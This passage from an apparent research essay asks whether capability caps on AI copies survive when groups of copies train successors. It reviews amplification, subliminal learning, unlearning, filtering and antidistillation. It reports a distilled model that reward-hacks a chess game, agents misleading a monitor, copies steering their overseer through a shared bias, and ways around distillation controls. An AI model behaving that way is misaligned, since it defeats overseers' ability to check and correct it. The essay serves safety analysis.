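Christiano argues that good behaviour should carry over from each round of training to the next. The first model imitates a well-meaning human, so it should behave like one. Each copy that assists the human does only what such a person might have done, so the group should behave that way too. The group is more capable than one copy, so it can judge what the next model does while that model is still learning. A person overseeing a far cleverer machine alone would not have this advantage. Copies of the next model then join the group and make it stronger.

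According to Christiano, a benign group trains a benign model only if researchers have found reliable ways to teach a model what people want and to keep it well-behaved on unfamiliar inputs. In his account, copies of a benign model also form a benign group only if the amplification method is sound. He noted that neither claim had been formalised.

He also requires each model only to be *corrigible*, not to have perfect values. This roughly means that it tries to help its user and leaves the user in control. A slightly imperfect helper should still let the user fix it, while a model with slightly wrong values might resist correction. A commenter who explained this hope warned that corrigibility may be as hard to learn as values.

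The group loses its advantage if the successor surpasses it, as the trained models in Zuo and colleagues' experiments surpassed the original copies' vote. When capped copies design a training method but supply no answers, the group may never have an advantage, because the successor's ability is not tied to the group's.

### Armstrong's criticisms

The researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that "preserving alignment" isn't a well-defined aim, because a system is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send or receive. It may be possible to show that a successor behaves as well as the old copies on the same tasks with the same options. But the developer wants the successor for harder tasks and will give it more options. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a cap, because all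 the evidence of the copies' good behaviour comes from when they were capped.

Armstrong also doubted that the human could keep control of the group. The human depends on copies to summarise information and predict what a plan will do, so the copies can steer the human by choosing which true statements to include. A bias they all share is enough to have this effect, even if they don't conspire.

Training could strengthen such a bias. Suppose the human looks through the copies' plans, stops at the first one that seems good, and trains the next model on it. This favours models that quickly produce plans the human accepts. If 10% of the plans are misleading and the human is twice as likely to accept a misleading plan as an honest one, about 18% of the accepted plans are misleading. If each new model reproduces the mix of accepted plans, the share reaches 64% after four rounds. Looking for corrupted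 copies may not help, because that favours copies that merely appear uncorrupted.

One reader replied that people could trace a fault to its source because the group's work is made up of small tasks they can inspect, though he admitted that distillation makes this messier. Armstrong had no real objection to the distillation step, which he considered an empirical matter. He was less sure of his last criticism, that anyone who had solved all these problems would no longer need the scheme. He was more sympathetic to a modest version, in which people amplify their abilities for a limited number of rounds and use the result to work on alignment.

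### Loss and correction over ten rounds

The scheme doesn't need perfect distillation. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, separates a Go program's skill from its alignment, meaning whether it is trying to win at all. If the network overvalues some bad positions, the search will steer towards them, but it also looks at what follows from those positions, and this corrects the values. The program works because search improves both skill and alignment by more than retraining the network reduces them. AlexMennen concludes that amplification with a human should aim for the same, so that each round repairs whatever damage the last distillation did.

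As an illustration, suppose the first model behaves well in every situation, and each distillation spoils 5% of the good behaviour it is meant to copy. Suppose also that the group corrects some fraction of the bad behaviour before the next distillation.

| Bad behaviour corrected per round | Good behaviour after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 77% | 60% | 0% |
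| One fifth | 95% | 84% | 81% | 79% |
| Half | 95% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

If each round preserves 95% of the previous model's good behaviour, then without correction the model behaves well only about 60% of the time after ten rounds (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Even modest correction stops the decline, but it doesn't bring the model back to 100%. A steady 90% might be acceptable for a weak model, but the 10% of cases where it behaves badly matter more as the model becomes more capable.

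The calculation also assumes that the group behaves better than its members, which may be false. Anthropic compared teams of AI agents with individual agents and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned. If forming a group removed another 2% of the good behaviour in each round, about 49% would be left after ten rounds.

Voting can remove rare, random misbehaviour. But it makes misbehaviour more likely on any request where each copy usually misbehaves, just as it favours a wrong answer that most copies give. Christiano has proposed a more elaborate check of this kind, and a commenter pointed out that it has the same weakness. The copies therefore need another way to find the requests on which they usually misbehave.

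### Traits that nobody can see in the training data

A group can correct only what it notices. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a phenomenon that they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats.
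2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. The researchers check that the data doesn't mention the trait, then train a student on it.
4. They ask the student about its preferences. It sometimes names cats as its favourite animal, although it has trained only on numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from different ones. Their theoretical explanation is that when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, training it to reproduce the teacher's outputs moves its weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved, whatever the outputs are about.

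Later experiments weakened this condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
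|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing a starting model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference when the student learns from numbers. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction.

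Students can also inherit traits other than harmless animal preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board. They then trained a student on number sequences from this teacher. The student tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Another teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, did this for 23.5% of such requests and never for requests with men's names or no names.

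Abilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. A teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. So if a developer tried to enforce a cap by removing a dangerous subject from the copies' record, the successor might still learn part of the skill.

This transfer is strongest when the successor is trained from the same base model as the copies. Good traits may pass to it unseen as well as bad ones, but in all of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments the student showed the trait less strongly than the teacher. The successor could therefore follow only sometimes a rule that the copies always follow. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the signal is mostly in a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different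 words, and masking those positions removes most of the transfer. But a developer would probably need to suspect the trait already to find those positions.

A successor built from a new, larger base model should pick up less from the text alone. But Tang and colleagues also tested distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. With this method, a 160-million-parameter model passed on its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model they tried, up to 2.8 billion parameters. This is some evidence that a weaker teacher can influence a stronger student. It doesn't show whether the student would keep a more complicated disposition, such as honesty under pressure, after further training made it much more capable.

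### Can a weaker teacher supervise a stronger student?

Even without hidden traits, copies may misjudge what a stronger successor should do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which OpenAI first released in 2023, studied a small-scale version of this problem. They trained a small model on correct answers, then used its answers, mistakes included, to train a much larger one. As a ceiling, they trained the same large model on correct answers. They measured success by

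performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied the teacher exactly would score 60% and recover none of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, an extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues explain that the student already has good representations of these tasks from its earlier training, so the teacher only has to bring them out. On chess puzzles, using a chain of increasingly large models, each supervising the next, improved the results. This chain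 resembles Christiano's rounds.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a successor to learn what its teachers meant without learning their mistakes. But it also suggests that capping the teachers' ability may not limit the successor's, since a single weak teacher was enough to bring out abilities beyond its own.

Results were worst on the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that human-level supervision alone would not be enough to align much stronger models. Except for the chess puzzles, where the model had to produce the best move itself, these tasks test only whether a model can recognise the right answer. A successor could identify what its overseers want and still act differently when they aren't checking. Mistakes by human-level copies may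 also be harder for a successor to disregard than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4, particularly if the copies and the successor learned the same misconception from the same texts.

By 2026, researchers were giving this problem to AI agents. Anthropic reported that its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether models that already help build their successors could also help align them.

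### Copies that repair the successor

If so, a successor wouldn't have to inherit good behaviour, because the copies could test it and correct what they found. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced three kinds of safety failure in language models. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the idea to ten:

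- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- following instructions hidden in the data a model processes
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the results. The agents weren't allowed to train the model on their own answers or on those of any larger model, so it couldn't just imitate a better-behaved model. For every failure, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as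 large.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result shows what repeated testing can achieve, but it doesn't establish that the agents had better ideas.

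In most of these experiments, a strong model repaired a much weaker one. In a capped system, a weaker model would train a stronger one, and Chen and colleagues tried one such case. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable (158 points to Sonnet's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

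Two points is a small lead, and the early version had already received some training on alignment. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the method would work on a successor so much more capable than the copies that they might not understand what they were auditing. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a successor would probably receive. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer who approved proposals.

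The agents could check their repairs against benchmarks, but many parts of alignment have none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in those parts, research by one generation of agents on the next could contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor their human supervisors notice. This could happen even if every agent was honest and trying to help. The developer would then release a misaligned successor while believing the alignment work had succeeded.

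## Can the cap be built into the models or their outputs?

A developer who doubts that a successor will behave well could try to keep it weak instead. The copies may stay under their cap because they lack knowledge, are too small, or were trained to hold back. Whether the successor also stays under the cap depends on which of these reasons applies, and on whether its training starts from the copies' weights or from random ones.

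### Knowledge that a student leaves behind

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) gave small language models two abilities and then tried to remove one. In one test, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then tried to remove its Korean. In another, they tried to remove a model's multiplication and division while keeping its addition and subtraction. To see how well the removal held, they trained each model on the removed material and measured how fast the ability came back.

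The first experiment tested an ideal case. One model had never seen any Korean, and a second model, which knew Korean, was trained to give the same outputs as the first. The two then behaved almost identically, but when both were trained on Korean, the second learned it much faster, so the knowledge was still in its weights. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the first.

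Developers don't usually have such an ideal model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore took a model with both abilities and applied unlearning, meaning methods meant to remove an ability from a finished model. They then distilled that model into one with random weights. This student relearned the removed ability much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The result was worse when unlearning had worked poorly. On arithmetic, the best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the permitted problems and 1.3% on the forbidden ones, while the weakest left it with 62% and 6.8%.

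This fits the experiments on subliminal learning, in which hidden traits passed most strongly between models that shared their starting weights. A developer who wants a gap in the copies' knowledge to last should therefore start the successor from new weights. That is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that only partly scrambles the old ones:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

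The constant α sets how much of the original weights is removed, from none at 0 to all at 1, and β sets the size of the noise. After scrambling the weights, the researchers trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. Larger values of α made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the model. The strongest setting was about as durable as retraining on filtered data and took 60–80% as much computation. On a larger model with 2 billion parameters, the method also lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, possibly because the repair used very little text.

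These students learned only from the teacher's predictions. A successor that also trains on ordinary web pages can learn the missing subject from those pages, even if the copies lack all knowledge of it. The developer then has to filter the successor's training data as well as the copies'.

### How well filtering holds

Filtering means leaving a subject out of the text that a model first learns from. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology texts as a stand-in for more dangerous material. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

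In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of models' training data. They compared dropping whole documents with dropping only the medical words and phrases inside them. With the finer filter, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both filters worked better on larger models.

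They also measured how much medical text it took to bring each of these models up to the level of an unfiltered one. The table gives the amounts relative to a model that had gone through unlearning instead:

| How the developer limited medical knowledge | Relative amount of text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 1 |
| Removing medical documents | 1.5 |
| Showing medical words but not training on them | 3 |
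| Hiding medical words altogether | 13 |

Developers can add to this protection. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to steer knowledge of a subject into a designated part of the network, which the developer can then delete. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less harm to other subjects than filtering caused, and it worked better than filtering when articles were wrongly labelled.

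Mistakes in labelling matter because models can learn a lot from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages, though its developers had meant to train it on English. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filters. All the models in these experiments were small by current standards.

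The developer also has to decide what to leave out of the training data. Copies trained without texts on machine learning would be poor at designing a successor, but they would also be of little use for the alignment research that Conjecture wants them to do.

### Why it is harder to filter out reasoning

These experiments removed subjects from the training data. A human-level cap is supposed to limit how well a copy thinks about any subject, and there is no obvious set of documents whose removal would do that.

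*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced which training documents most influenced a model's answers. Individual documents mattered more for factual answers than for reasoning, and the ones that influenced one mathematical problem tended to influence others of the same type. The year a bridge opened may appear on only a handful of pages, but examples of checking a result by working backwards appear in accounting manuals, physics lessons and repair guides, so a filter that removed them all would remove much of the data.

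O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is similarly limited for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text without making their models reliably safer. This may be because a model needs precise knowledge to answer a technical question but not to be rude.

Training on a collective's work makes this difference larger. Copies that lack an arbitrary fact can't pass it on, and any guesses they make will mostly be wrong. But the record will contain many examples of long and careful reasoning, often better than one copy could produce within its budget. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) gave models either relevant facts or advice on method, such as how to divide a problem and check the answer. Both helped, but the advice helped more across tasks and types of model. The models received this advice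 along with the problem and didn't train on it, so the result only suggests what a student might gain from training on it. To keep the successor's reasoning under the cap, a developer would have to delete the best reasoning from the record, but the record is worth training on mainly because of that reasoning.

### How a group could fill the gap

The copies can work out some missing facts from others. If a developer removes every mention of the boiling point of acetone, a common solvent, the copies still know that the next two chemicals in the same series boil at 80 °C and 102 °C. Subtracting the 22-degree difference from 80 °C gives an estimate of 58 °C for acetone, close to the true value of 56 °C.

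*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that after unlearning, facts can often still be inferred in this way, through several steps of reasoning from the facts that remain. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found the same with other questions and methods. A collective can exploit this especially well because it can follow chains of reasoning too long for one copy's budget. For example, after Lee and colleagues removed an arithmetic ability, their student could still add. A group of such students, once told that multiplication is repeated addition, could work out the multiplication table and write it down. The researchers tested how fast one model relearned from examples, so their result doesn't rule this out.

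*UnUnlearning* (2024) distinguishes axioms, the facts a model is given, from theorems, the knowledge it derives from them. Even a model that never saw a subject in training can reason about it once it has the axioms, which experiments and literature searches can both supply. In the acetone example, a copy with a laboratory could heat a sample and read the thermometer, and a copy with a search engine could look the number up.

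The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues also answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, stopped them from using the passage, though no combination of safeguards withstood every test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the ability to use supplied knowledge can be convenient. A company could keep a sensitive subject out of its models' weights and give them a database on it when they work for trusted users. But the record of that work would contain some of the subject, so the company would have to guard the record as carefully as the database. Otherwise the next model could be trained on it and learn the subject permanently.

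The group needs correct material, which may be hard to produce. A thousand copies can write hundreds of millions of tokens in a day, but most of their writing about an unfamiliar subject would be wrong unless they could check it. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for building the fairly harmless dataset and tests they used, and they expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computation. A knowledge limit is therefore strongest where facts are arbitrary, unpublished and expensive to test, and weakest where a computer can check a guess, as in much of mathematics and programming.

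### When the student is too small

A student the same size as the copies may have no room left to improve, for example because it runs out of storage. A network with 1 billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, and in practice holds less. If a thousand copies have each studied a different field, a student the size of one copy may be too small to store everything they found.

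A cap on storage restricts a model's skill much less than its memory, because one good method can replace many memorised answers. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, but someone who can carry digits needs to memorise only the 100 sums of two single digits. A student model that learns a better method from the collective may improve and even free up storage.

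Computation per answer is a firmer limit. A network passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many sequential steps it can take per token. If it can take 20, a problem that needs at least 1,000 sequential steps takes at least 50 tokens, and training on the collective's work can't reduce that to 30. The limit disappears if the developer permits longer answers.

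It is hard to know whether a model has reached its size limit. Some of the same-size experiments produced large gains, so those models had not reached theirs. A student may also stop improving because of a poor training method or too little data. Training larger students on the same record could reveal a size limit, but those students would no longer be held back by it. A cap based on size therefore lasts only as long as everyone with access to the record keeps their models small.

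Larger models may also overcome a knowledge limit more easily. Rathi and Radford found that filtering hurt larger models more, but that they then needed less medical text to recover, relative to the computation used for their original training. So a larger successor trained on thoroughly filtered data might know very little about a subject but still learn it readily if the copies' record contained it.

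### When the copies hold back

The experiment with Korean suggests that copies could regain withheld abilities. The model behaved almost exactly as if it knew no Korean, yet it could relearn the language quickly. A behavioural test would not have distinguished it from a model that truly knew none.

Restraint can also weaken unintentionally. O'Brien and colleagues took models with the safeguard that disrupts internal processing and trained them on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to the suppressed subject. The safeguard quickly became ineffective, but the same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also warns that unrelated training can accidentally bring back suppressed behaviour, especially if the developer chooses poor training settings. A developer who retrains restrained copies on their own harmless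 joint work could therefore release an ability that was absent from the records and that no copy had displayed.

A successor with new weights avoids this problem. If the copies never displayed the ability, the successor would have to learn it from somewhere else. But it may not learn the copies' restraint either. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) note in *Antidistillation Sampling* that distilled models often fail to inherit their teachers' resistance to misuse. A successor that later acquired the ability might therefore use it freely.

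The developer can train restraint into the successor again, and this may be easier if the successor lacks the relevant knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The models trained with medical words hidden refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained with medical words hidden only has to recognise that the words are unfamiliar. Hiding words would help with a subject the successor still doesn't know, but probably not with one it has since learned from the collective.

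### Would a cognitive emulation system keep its bound?

Conjecture hopes to get a more dependable limit by building systems, called CoEms, whose abilities people understand. Suppose it succeeds, and a thousand CoEms work on engineering problems and keep full records of how they reached each design. Somebody then trains an ordinary neural network on the best of these records.

The bound on a CoEm depends on its makers knowing how each ability arises. The network can be trained without that knowledge, because training only rewards it for producing similar text, which it may do by a quite different method. Lee and colleagues' models are a small example of how matched outputs can come from models with different hidden knowledge. So nothing except its own size and training data would keep the network within the CoEm's bound.

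Making a CoEm easier to understand need not make its work harder to copy, and its records might even be unusually good training material. A CoEm is supposed to reason in steps that people can follow, and the evidence on advice about method suggests that such steps are the most useful for training other models.

Conjecture could fairly answer that it didn't promise this. Its bound applies to the whole system, so it should cover a group of CoEms and the rules they follow as well as each CoEm alone, but the ordinary network isn't part of that system. Conjecture says that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster, and that CoEms are not a solution to misuse. The proposal is meant to make a safe outcome possible for people who want one.

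Human beings fail this test too, because language models trained on text that people wrote already know more subjects than any person does, even though every writer was within the human range. Conjecture's litmus test is that a CoEm should be able to replace the humans in any scheme. By that test, a CoEm that both people and networks can learn from is working as intended. The practical difference is that a thousand CoEms could write much faster than people.

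Somebody would probably want to build the network. Conjecture concedes that its approach is a slower way to advanced AI and compares it with Deep Blue, a chess program that needed a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than the simpler AlphaZero. A company that owned the records would have a similar choice between adding to a hand-built system and training a network on that system's output, and nothing in the CoEm's construction prevents the company from training the network.

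### Making the outputs harder to learn from

If the models can't enforce the cap, a developer might try to make their outputs less useful as training data. The simplest method is to hide the reasoning and release only the answer or a summary. This can help, since in the debate experiments on same-size students, a model trained on correct answers without reasoning got worse at grade-school mathematics. But an overseer who sees only answers also misses the reasoning that could reveal a mistake or a bad intention.

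Savani and colleagues tried to leave the reasoning visible but make it useless to a student. A language model usually has several acceptable next tokens to choose from, and their method, antidistillation sampling, favours those that would do a student harm. It uses a third model, called the proxy, as a stand-in for the unknown student:

1. The developer works out how to change the proxy's weights so that it gets worse at a task, and saves a slightly worse version.
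2. Each time the teacher has to pick a token, both versions of the proxy rate all the options.
3. The program raises the chance of tokens that the worse version prefers more strongly than the original does, because training on those would push a student in the same bad direction.

The chance of picking a token is proportional to

exp(log *p* / τ + λΔ), where Δ = (log *p*₋ − log *p*₀) / ε

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for the token, τ is the temperature, *p*₋ and *p*₀ are the probabilities from the worse and the original proxy, ε is the size of the change between them, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their Δs are −1 and +1. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the probabilities become about 36% and 64%, so the teacher now usually picks what was its second choice.

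The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the student had 3 billion and differed in design from the proxy. With the method on, the teacher could still answer 70% of mathematics problems correctly, while training on its reasoning left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature could do the same damage to the student, but only by reducing the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

The method requires two extra evaluations of the proxy for every token, and it affects the text. At a mild setting, the published examples read almost normally. At the setting with about 70% accuracy, one answer to a question about the price of paintings began by repeating the word "fiber" and stating that the model only handled requests in a certain computer format, then solved the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes similar damage,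 including sudden changes of language, and argues that final-answer accuracy is not enough to judge such a method. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method that rewrites the finished reasoning instead, trying to keep it readable, and reports that this weakened student models of up to 32 billion parameters.

These defences may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that they lose their effect when the student is trained further. They are also aimed at outsiders, typically a competitor who collects a model's answers. The developer that runs the copies has the original reasoning and the weights, and can switch the defence off whenever it wants to train a successor, so spoiled outputs could at most stop somebody else from exceeding the cap.

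### Why useful work has to stay readable

The answer to the question about paintings is 1,200. A customer can use that number without seeing the reasoning, and a student learns little from the number alone. But in the most valuable work a collective could do, the product contains the reasoning.

A mathematician needs every step of a proof. If the copies leave out the difficult ones, nobody can check the result, and if they replace a correct symbol with one that would confuse a student, the proof may no longer be valid. Code has to run, which leaves little room for second-best tokens, and a wrong one can break the program. The copies could write working code that is deliberately hard to follow, but engineers who have to review it for security holes or repair it two years later would then have the same difficulty as the student.

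Safety research has the strictest requirement, because if capped copies propose a way to align a stronger system, people have to understand the argument well enough to rely on it in high-stakes decisions. But a text that explains a new method clearly to a sceptical expert is also excellent training data. The developer could keep such work secret, which would stop outsiders from training on it but also from finding its mistakes.

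## Can limits on the group and on training hold where a cap on each copy fails?

If a cap can't be enforced through the models or their outputs, rules about what people may do with the copies might enforce it. The cap would last only if no permitted group could produce a system above it with the resources the group is allowed to use.

### The condition for a lasting cap

A rule about single copies doesn't meet this condition by itself, in the same way that limiting each number to 100 doesn't limit their sums. The numbers up to 100 are not closed under addition, because two of them, such as 60 and 60, can add up to more than 100. For a cap to last, the set of capped systems has to be closed under everything that permitted groups can do, including training.

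The condition applies to every possible group of capped systems, including groups of future systems. Suppose the cap is a score of 100, today's copies score 60, and a thousand of them can produce a successor that scores 80. A developer who tested only this step would conclude that the cap was safe, but copies of the successor might produce a system that scores 110. Groups also include people. If a laboratory's human staff can build a system above the cap with the computers they are allowed to use, the cap fails even without help from the copies.

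Some arrangements do meet the condition. For example, a thousand copies could work in a sealed building whose computers can run the model but can't change its weights. Their only output would be one yes-or-no answer a day to a question about a safety argument. They couldn't train a successor inside the building, and a year of their answers would come to 365 bits, about a third of what fits in one text message. That is too little to teach a model much or to describe a new training method. But the people outside would have to accept every answer without being able to check it.

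Keeping the copies away from training hardware is not enough if their full output leaves the facility, because someone else can train a model on it. It is also hard to do, since the chips that run a model can usually train one too.

The condition also holds if the copies' joint work is no better than one copy could do, as with the checked invoices. It holds too if nobody has enough computing power to train a system above the cap, however good the copies' data and ideas are.

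### Does the condition ask for too much?

Groups may gain so little from working together that no rule is needed, as in some of the same-size experiments and in Tran and Kiela's debates. If this were true of all groups and all tasks, distilling a group's joint output would not produce a stronger model. But an experiment that finds no gain covers only the methods somebody tried, and a cap needs an upper limit on what any permitted method could achieve, which nobody has established. Capped copies might also find a better training method, even if voting and debate did not improve their answers.

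A more practical objection is that the condition demands impossibility when a delay would do. If producing a stronger successor takes months and other people can see it happening, they can step in. The cap then holds as long as

time to exceed the cap > time to notice + time to act

This is a reasonable aim, and a regulator could meet it more easily than the strict condition, but that depends on how long a round takes. Luo and colleagues' most compute-intensive method for training an 8B student took only about 20 hours on eight processors. At that speed, a developer reviewed every three months could complete more than a hundred training runs between reviews, and one successful round may be enough to break the cap. Stopping the loop afterwards doesn't undo that round, so someone would still have to delete the successor's weights or lock them away.

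The objection is stronger for a successor that needs months of training in a huge data centre. Whether a loop is slow and visible therefore depends largely on how much computation it needs.

### Fewer, slower or more isolated copies

A regulator could limit the group by restricting how many copies run, how fast they work and what they tell one another. These limits apply before anyone has produced a record worth training on.

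A limit on the number of copies has to come with a limit on time, because ten copies working for 100 days can make as many attempts as 1,000 copies working for one day. Isolating the copies stops them from debating or dividing a task into parts, but it doesn't prevent voting or selection, which a developer can do later with their separate answers. The developer's staff could also carry messages between the copies.

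These limits are costly, because they directly reduce the benefit of having many copies.

A developer can easily count its own copies, but outsiders mostly have to count chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, proposes that inspectors monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This would indirectly limit the number of copies in an unmonitored group, but the limit depends on the model's size. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. At 30% of their peak speed, 16 H100s could run roughly 3,000 copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, each writing 100 tokens a second, or 60 copies of a model with 400 billion.

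People could continue to run existing models inside the monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose to restrict training because controls on inference (running a finished model) would be more invasive. An inspector can't tell from the chips alone whether a thousand copies are serving a thousand customers or working on one project, so the inspector would have to look at what people are asking the copies to do.

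### Keeping the copies' work out of training data

Another option is to let the group work but forbid anyone to train on the results. A provider can put such a rule in its terms of service by barring customers from using its outputs to train competing models.

Such a rule is hard to enforce. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories broke its terms and regional restrictions by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax generated over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so a single account need not have looked unusual. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and many variations of one prompt aimed at the same skill.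 One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training, but when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This account comes from a competitor, and Anthropic doesn't measure how much the three laboratories' models gained. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. In *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) treats the accusation as part of a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

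Even perfect enforcement of these terms wouldn't protect a per-copy cap, because they restrict outsiders but not the provider. The defences that make outputs less useful for training a student model have the same limit. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and notes that leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The developer that runs the copies has the best access to their work, so a rule that protected the cap would have to apply to that developer too.

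The rule would also have to cover any grades and training tasks the copies produce, because a successor could learn from these without training on any of the copies' answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a rubric, using it as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning, and that laboratories also use such access to generate training tasks.

An auditor could check compliance by comparing a successor's training data with logs of the copies' work. The draft treaty would give inspectors access to all the code and data for larger training runs. The comparison works only while the copies' work stays private. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), publicly accessible synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer that trains on web pages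 could then break the rule without knowing it.

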